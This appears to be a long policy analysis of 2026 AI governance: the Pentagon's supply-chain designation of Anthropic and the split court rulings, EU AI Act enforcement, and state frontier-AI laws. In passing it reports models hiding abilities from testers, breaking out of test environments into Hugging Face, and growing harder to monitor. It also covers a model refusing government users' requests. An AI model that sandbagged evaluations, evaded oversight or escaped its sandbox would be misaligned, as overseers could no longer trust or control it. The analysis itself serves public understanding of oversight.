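On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national-security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, gives agency heads a similar power over information technology more broadly. Both require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither authorises a boycott like the one Hegseth announced, and government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for it.

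Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin, California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
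| Does Anthropic meet the definition? | No | Yes |
| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth did not properly consider them | Hegseth could reasonably reject them |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
| Due process | Violated | Satisfied |
| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The statutory rulings are compatible because the statutes are worded differently, but the constitutional rulings conflict because the judges drew opposite conclusions from the same events about why the Pentagon acted.

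### Why the California judge ruled for Anthropic

The government's original case depended on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the designation. It warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's undisputed evidence showed that a model on the Pentagon's systems does not change, that Anthropic cannot reach it or see the prompts, and that any replacement must first pass the Pentagon's own tests. The government's lawyers then relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

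Lin answered that many defence software suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. In her view, Anthropic differed only because it had questioned the Pentagon and publicly explained why it refused the contract terms. Section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, which an open contract dispute does not resemble. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. His notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, instead of from the intelligence official specified in the rules.

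On retaliation, she relied partly on Michael's memo, in which he said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Trump and Hegseth had also attacked the company's ideology when they announced the measures. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

That email is strong evidence that Michael did not expect sabotage, but weaker evidence of retaliation, because an official who thought the contract dispute had created the risk might expect a deal to remove it. The government weakened this explanation, however, by arguing in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said.

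Lin let the Pentagon choose other suppliers and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### Why the appeals court split

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case proceeded. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having a court manage military AI supplies "during an active military conflict".

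In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (September 2026), the D.C. Circuit held that section 4713 covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that the company wrote and to refuse some tasks. The majority counted this as manipulating the product, and did not need to find that Anthropic intended any harm.

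Katsas pointed to times when these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed its use in an overseas military operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

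The incidents are less alarming in Lin's account. The known refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency that was using the commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a conversation with a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. A commander could still dislike learning of a supplier's doubts during an operation, but that is also a reason to switch suppliers through ordinary purchasing.

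The D.C. Circuit majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that cancelling contracts for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much. It also noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

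On speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and acted only when the company rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. On due process, it held that Anthropic could respond after the designation because the Pentagon needed to act fast. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. The urgency argument is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's order to remove Claude within 180 days, during which it wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the model. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that it did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, 16 days after its date.

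Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" as limited to subversive or deceptive acts because the words before it are "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Congress, she wrote, had foreign saboteurs in mind, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that a contractor enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the label. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

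The text gives support to both readings. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate", although an existing law used "adversary" and "subvert", which favours Katsas's reading. But if "manipulate" covers any deliberate control over how a product works, the references to sabotage and malice add almost nothing, which favours Henderson's. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress had described the threats it meant to address.

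### What limits the majority's reasoning

If influence over a product were enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate any AI developer, since every developer trains its models and decides what they should refuse. National Law Review extends the point to ordinary software companies, which can push updates or cut off a customer that does not pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds the example of a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, but this example is weaker because section 4713 concerns information technology.

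Katsas's phrase "willing and able" offers one limit, since a software company may be able to block a military use without ever having said that it would. But this gives AI developers little protection, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures should be another limit, though the majority let the government reject such measures to avoid a long review, a reason almost any agency could give.

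A narrower reading would require that a supplier refuse a contract term the Pentagon considers essential and be able to build that refusal into its product. This would protect most software companies but still leave a developer exposed whenever it insisted on a limit to military use.

The government's best answer is that armed forces must know what a system will do before they rely on it. A company that objects to a use on principle, and also shapes the model's judgement, has a motive and a means to make it refuse. Even if the company intends no sabotage, a model trained on general principles might refuse in a situation that nobody had tested. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to this uncertainty (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

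Testing may not remove the risk of a hidden restriction, since a model such as OpenAI's Astra can hide abilities from its testers. But that problem affects every developer's models, and in the California case the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A developer that signs the "all lawful uses" clause could hide a restriction just as easily, so the Pentagon would be relying on the developer's promise not to.

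The best argument for using a supply-chain power is that if the government only cancelled its own contracts, Claude would remain inside products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has suspended or debarred. Under those rules, the company normally gets notice and a chance to respond first. That would have taken longer but might have corrected the mistaken claim about remote control.

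### How other developers responded to the terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was writing about a rival on the day his company lost the business, so his description may not be reliable. But if the Pentagon did let OpenAI keep its own safety controls, it probably objected more to the contractual ban in Anthropic's case than to a developer's influence over its model.

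Hegseth's January order applied to all AI suppliers, so others that sign new Pentagon contracts should face the same clause. He said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests the companies resisted little, but this is only one side's account of the negotiation. Some OpenAI and Google employees, however, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities.

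### Contractors and the request for rehearing

Contractors must still comply with the section 4713 designation, although Lin issued a permanent injunction in the other case, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A standard contract clause forbids them from using excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". This plainly covers Claude in software that a company builds for the Pentagon, but it is less clear whether the clause covers Claude in an accounting tool that the company uses for all its work. Some contractors may drop Claude entirely to be safe, which would partly achieve the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

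Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. The estimate includes the effects of measures that Lin has since blocked. The harm also spread beyond defence. One partner switched from Claude to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

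Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. By April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to deploy the company's Mythos model. Hegseth did not soften his position. When he welcomed the June export order, he called the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic "the right move", Rozenshtein reported.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all the court's active judges. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one covering every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

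Courts seldom grant requests for rehearing by the full court, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it would need evidence of subversion or deception, or the slower debarment process, to make its contractors stop using it.

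## The European Union's systemic-risk category and its enforcement

The EU's AI Act contains rules written for AI models, unlike the export and purchasing laws that American officials relied on in the disputes over Claude. It creates a category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and sets out how a model enters it, how the developer can object and what the developer must do meanwhile. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. By late November 2026, the office was known to have used that power only to ask developers questions.

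### How a model enters the category

Under Article 51, a model enters the category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission describes as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the number of registered users among these criteria. The Commission could therefore designate a model with modest training compute and a very large audience.

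The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. For example, if a developer decides on 10 February to start a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations on 1 March, it already knows the model will pass the threshold and must notify the Commission by 24 February, before training begins. If the developer does not notify the Commission and the Commission finds out about the model, it can still designate the model as one with systemic risk.

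The developer may argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The developer bears the burden of proof, which is harder to meet in the example because the model does not exist yet. The Commission's guidelines therefore accept forecasts of test results, such as extrapolations from smaller models. According to Quinn Emanuel, the guidelines also strongly advise developers to describe the model's architecture, data and training methods.

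A developer whose model the Commission has designated is in a different position:

| | Model above 10^25 operations | Model designated by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | When the model meets the threshold | When the Commission informs the developer |
| When the developer can object | With its notification | By requesting reassessment, at the earliest six months after the decision |
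| What it must show | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments that the model poses no systemic risk | "Objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision |

A developer must give new reasons when it requests a reassessment, so it cannot repeat its original case. If it thinks the Commission misread the law, it has to go to the EU's courts. The Commission concedes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

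A developer that contests its model's classification must still meet the duties while the Commission considers the objection. Suppose a model passes the threshold on 1 April and the Commission answers the developer's arguments on 1 July. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it tells the developer. If it rejects them, a developer that ignored the duties while waiting has broken the law for three months. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, but a slow answer does not delay a release because the developer needs no approval to put the model on the market.

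The right to object may become more useful as the leading models improve. A new model trained with about as much compute as GPT-4 would pass the threshold, but its developer could show fairly easily that it falls well short of the most advanced models. The procedure can therefore correct some misclassifications without a change in the law, but developers have to prepare a case for each such model, and the AI Office's staff have to read it.

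Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade-secret protection. Sixteen months after the duty took effect, no public list appears to exist. The Commission's overview of the obligations, its guide to Article 52 and its page on the Code of Practice do not include one. Outsiders can guess that the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in the category, but cannot check which others are, or whether any developer has persuaded the Commission to leave a model out.

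The European Commission had not formally changed the threshold either. In May 2026 its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review", and the Act's official text still gave 10^25 as of 27 July. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so a long review is open to criticism.

### What the developer must do

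Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, including open-weight ones:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
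- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft.

These duties cover more dangers than the American category, which officially depends only on cyber capability. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists loss of control, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

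The Act applies to models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The Commission reads this broadly, so a developer that never sells a model may still be covered if the model does internal work essential to a product that other people use. An unreleased model that is only being tested is less clearly covered under this reading. No court has ruled on the limits of the rule, which matter because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

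Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A developer can therefore face full enforcement for a newer model but not for an older one still in use.

### The Code of Practice

"Adequate" security and "state-of-the-art" testing could mean many things, so the Commission had independent experts write a code that turns the duties into specific commitments. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, has 12 commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Its methods include red-teaming, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task.

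Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the European Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories do. The Commission may also count a developer's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A developer that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects the Commission to examine non-signatories more closely.

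The Code gives companies only partial legal protection. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that EU law recognises, give a company a legal presumption that it complies. The Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models. This may be one reason developers care who writes future standards. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among those pushing for industry to lead.

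Signing the Code can also make a breach easier to prove. To show that a company's security is not "adequate", officials have to argue about what the word means, but they can check a signatory against the particular measures it promised. For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fulfilled every commitment as acting in good faith. A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time but remains bound by the Act.

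### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories to the Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Besides its legal benefits, signing probably required fewer changes from the leading American developers than from others, since several already published safety policies with their own capability thresholds. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had criticised the Code.

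Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the AI Act required. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It said it supported AI safety but regarded the copyright provisions as overreach and other parts of the rules as harmful to innovation.

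Meta's complaint about the Code has some basis when it comes to outside testing. The Code generally expects signatories to bring in independent evaluators, whereas the Commission's summary of Article 55 lists evaluation and adversarial testing as requirements without specifying who must do them. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters in November 2026 that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the AI Office enforces the Act on that reading, Meta will still face the duty it objected to, despite refusing the Code.

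The list of signatories has changed little among the leading developers. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named 21 full signatories. Meta had still not signed, and xAI had still signed only one chapter. Small organisations such as Re-AuditIA and Virtuo Turing, which were on the European Commission (2025) list a year earlier, no longer appeared. No major American developer has left, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have not joined.

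### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos Preview had produced no agreement on access. The British institute had already tested Mythos, although the UK has no comparable law. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access.

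The European Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the full rule, which is the higher of 3% and €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The 7% maximum given in some press coverage applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) explains.

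*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. It postponed the main rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and later. News coverage focused on this delay, but the regulation did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that it also strengthened enforcement powers. Where a company builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises both. For such products, the Office can also inspect the company's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq.

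The AI Office says its first tool is private "technical compliance dialogues", and it reserves its formal powers for cases where these fail. It held such talks throughout the first year. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, described its approach before August as "very cooperative".

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them.

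Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In an October interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

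The European Commission's letters were titled "Simple request for information", but answering them is mandatory. Under Article 91, a provider of a general-purpose model must supply what the Commission asks for. Its lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for errors. According to Mondaq, a developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3%. The Commission must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. By contrast, Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic gave no reason for the restriction.

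On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's testing incidents. Both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Foo (2026), but Virkkunen said it still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were responsible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about changes to the companies' safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

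Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on companies to report incidents without undue delay, because they cannot report what they have not noticed. Anthropic, for example, discovered its incidents only by searching old test records. It would be more useful to check whether a developer's monitoring would catch such an incident, and the August questions about monitoring are a start.

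### How well the Commission answers its critics

Developers complain that the duties are vague, and the Commission has partly conceded the point. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on the Code's Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for risk. One of the report's research questions is "How should Commitment 8 be interpreted?" The commitment calls for a developer to assign four roles (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work) and to have a "healthy risk culture". The report compares these requirements with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist.

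The checklist will help, but it appeared more than a year after the Code and almost three months after fines became possible. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the Code. Some vagueness is justified, because a law that named particular tests in 2024 would have omitted the cyber capabilities that alarmed governments in 2026, while a duty to use state-of-the-art methods adjusts as the methods improve. But much of the detail emerges in private dialogues, so when a developer settles a question with the AI Office, its competitors may not learn the answer.

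The criticism about staffing is harder to answer. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, who may be much the same group. Before enforcement began, Virkkunen said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the advocacy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That estimate is probably high, because Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement. Even so, before it evaluates any models, a team of about 40 has to read the replies of more than 30 companies, advise signatories and judge any objections to classification.

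The Commission replies that it can draw on outside expertise. Its scientific panel has 60 members, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, advises it on testing. The Commission says it has also invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating AI agents. Contractors can run tests, and the panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. But the Commission's own staff must decide whether a developer has broken the law and defend that decision in court against a company that can afford many more lawyers.

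In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued in November that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. The organizations want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The EU already has the legal powers for most of this. It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough engineers to use them, and an evaluation of one leading model would be better evidence than any staffing figure.

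Critics also say that models are changing faster than the rules. Virkkunen replied in October that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle and that the scientific panel advises the Commission, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported. Her answer is fairly convincing about the Act's duties, because the law applied to agents that attack other companies even though its drafters had not described that case.

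It is much less convincing about the threshold, which better algorithms weaken in Europe as they do in the United States. The Commission can designate an efficient model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but no designation has become public. Anthropic's disclosure about the compute behind its 2026 models suggests that a strong model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may come soon, and the Commission will then need a quick way to recognise it.

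Asked about executives who warn that AI could destroy humanity, Virkkunen suggested that such statements might be marketing and said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also worried that competition was pushing companies to release models without enough testing. The Act lets the Commission address that concern by restricting a model for poor risk management, without having to prove that the model has already caused harm.

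### The contrast with American practice

A developer in Europe has much of what De Mooy asks the American government to provide. It can read the criteria in a published law and calculate in advance whether its model meets the threshold. It can argue against the classification, request a reassessment of a designation and go to court. The Commission must state the legal basis for its requests for information, and the fines have a known maximum. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the NSA applies a secret test and a developer has no right of appeal.

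The European and American systems share some faults. Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline for answering a developer's objection, and the American framework has no rule on extensions. The public also learns little from either system, because the Commission has not published the list of models that EU law requires, and its compliance dialogues are as private as the talks in Washington.

The American system is faster and has produced more results. Officials examined GPT-5.6 before its public release, and OpenAI made changes during the talks. The Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to shut off two models within hours. The European Commission's first known formal step came three weeks after it gained its powers, and ten weeks later it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had. The Commission could also order a withdrawal, but it says it prefers to begin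 with dialogue, which would be a poor way to handle a dangerous ability discovered the day after a release.

The European system may also be orderly partly because it has been little used. No developer is publicly known to have contested a classification, and no court has reviewed one. The Commission has yet to publicly reject a developer's argument against classification or designate a model against its developer's wishes, so developers do not know how much evidence they need for an argument to count as "sufficiently substantiated".

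## State laws and the attempts to override them

Some American states have made mandatory some safety measures that the federal government leaves voluntary for AI developers. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Connecticut's law protects employees who warn of danger. The Trump administration has tried since 2025 to override state AI laws, which it regards as a burden on the industry. In early December 2026 all four laws still stood, but only California's requirements and some of Connecticut's had taken effect.

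### Promises that become binding

The laws of California, New York and Illinois each require a large frontier developer (one that has trained a model above the compute threshold and has annual revenue above $500 million) to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it reduces the danger, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it manages internal use of its models. The company chooses what the framework says on each subject, including any capability thresholds, but can face a penalty for breaking its own rules.

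All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

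A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role when it releases a new frontier model. Roughly every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may not make materially false statements about these risks or its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. State officials do not approve models before release and cannot block a release on safety grounds.

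Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which are narrowly defined. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model each count only if they lead to death or injury. The other two kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

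Nothing published about OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in suggests injuries or damage on the required scale, so only the deception case could apply. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that escapes a test environment has deceived its developer. McCandlish blamed the compute threshold for leaving the break-in unregulated, but a lower threshold might not have made it reportable.

### The four laws compared

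| | California | New York | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | None |
| Incident report due | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | None |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 | None |
| Filing and fee | None | Every two years | Yearly, from January 2027 | None |
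| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Yes, since October 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Nobody |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1,000 |

Each state's attorney general brings the cases under its law. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

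New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, describes the deadline as one of the most contested points in the negotiations. A short deadline does little if the developer has not noticed the incident. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to find out what its model had done to Hugging Face.

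Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports any material departure from the law's requirements and the reasons for it, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor checks the developer against its own framework and the act's other duties, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

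Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Outsiders will be able to see for the first time which companies accept that they are in this category. They cannot yet see this in the EU because the European Commission has not published its list of models. A company's absence from the Illinois list would not show whether it should have filed, since developers count their own training compute.

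The frontier-model part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) protects only employees. A developer may not punish staff who work on catastrophic risks for raising a concern internally, and large developers must set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027. The act's definition of catastrophic risk does not include evasion of human control. The maximum penalty is $1,000, so the provision probably matters mostly because it gives employees a law to cite.

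Even the larger penalties are modest. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, the smallest that the heavier duties cover. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million. If a state found that a developer had broken its safety promises, the public consequences might hurt it more than the fine.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

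OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Meta and Google also objected. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained many of them and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

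The law he signed a year later, SB 53, still singles out the largest models by training compute, though the duties changed much more than the classification. The law firm Steptoe attributes the narrower version partly to an expert working group that Newsom had set up, and notes that earlier proposals included a "kill switch" and third-party audits. In SB 53's findings, the legislature also acknowledges that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. For them, the main change was that the state could now sue if they broke their promises.

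Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of its own requirements, and it welcomed the signed law as a step towards harmonisation with federal rules. SB 53 grants a small part of OpenAI's request by letting developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting instead of California's requirements, if the Office of Emergency Services designates it as at least substantially equivalent.

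New York's law changed in a similar way. The original text, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, barred a large developer from deploying a model that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed the amended law, which follows California's and no longer bans deploying such models.

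Illinois then passed a law requiring the audits that California had dropped. The vote was 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk. Developers have so far avoided a state veto over releases, but states have gone beyond the duties that developers accepted in 2025.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

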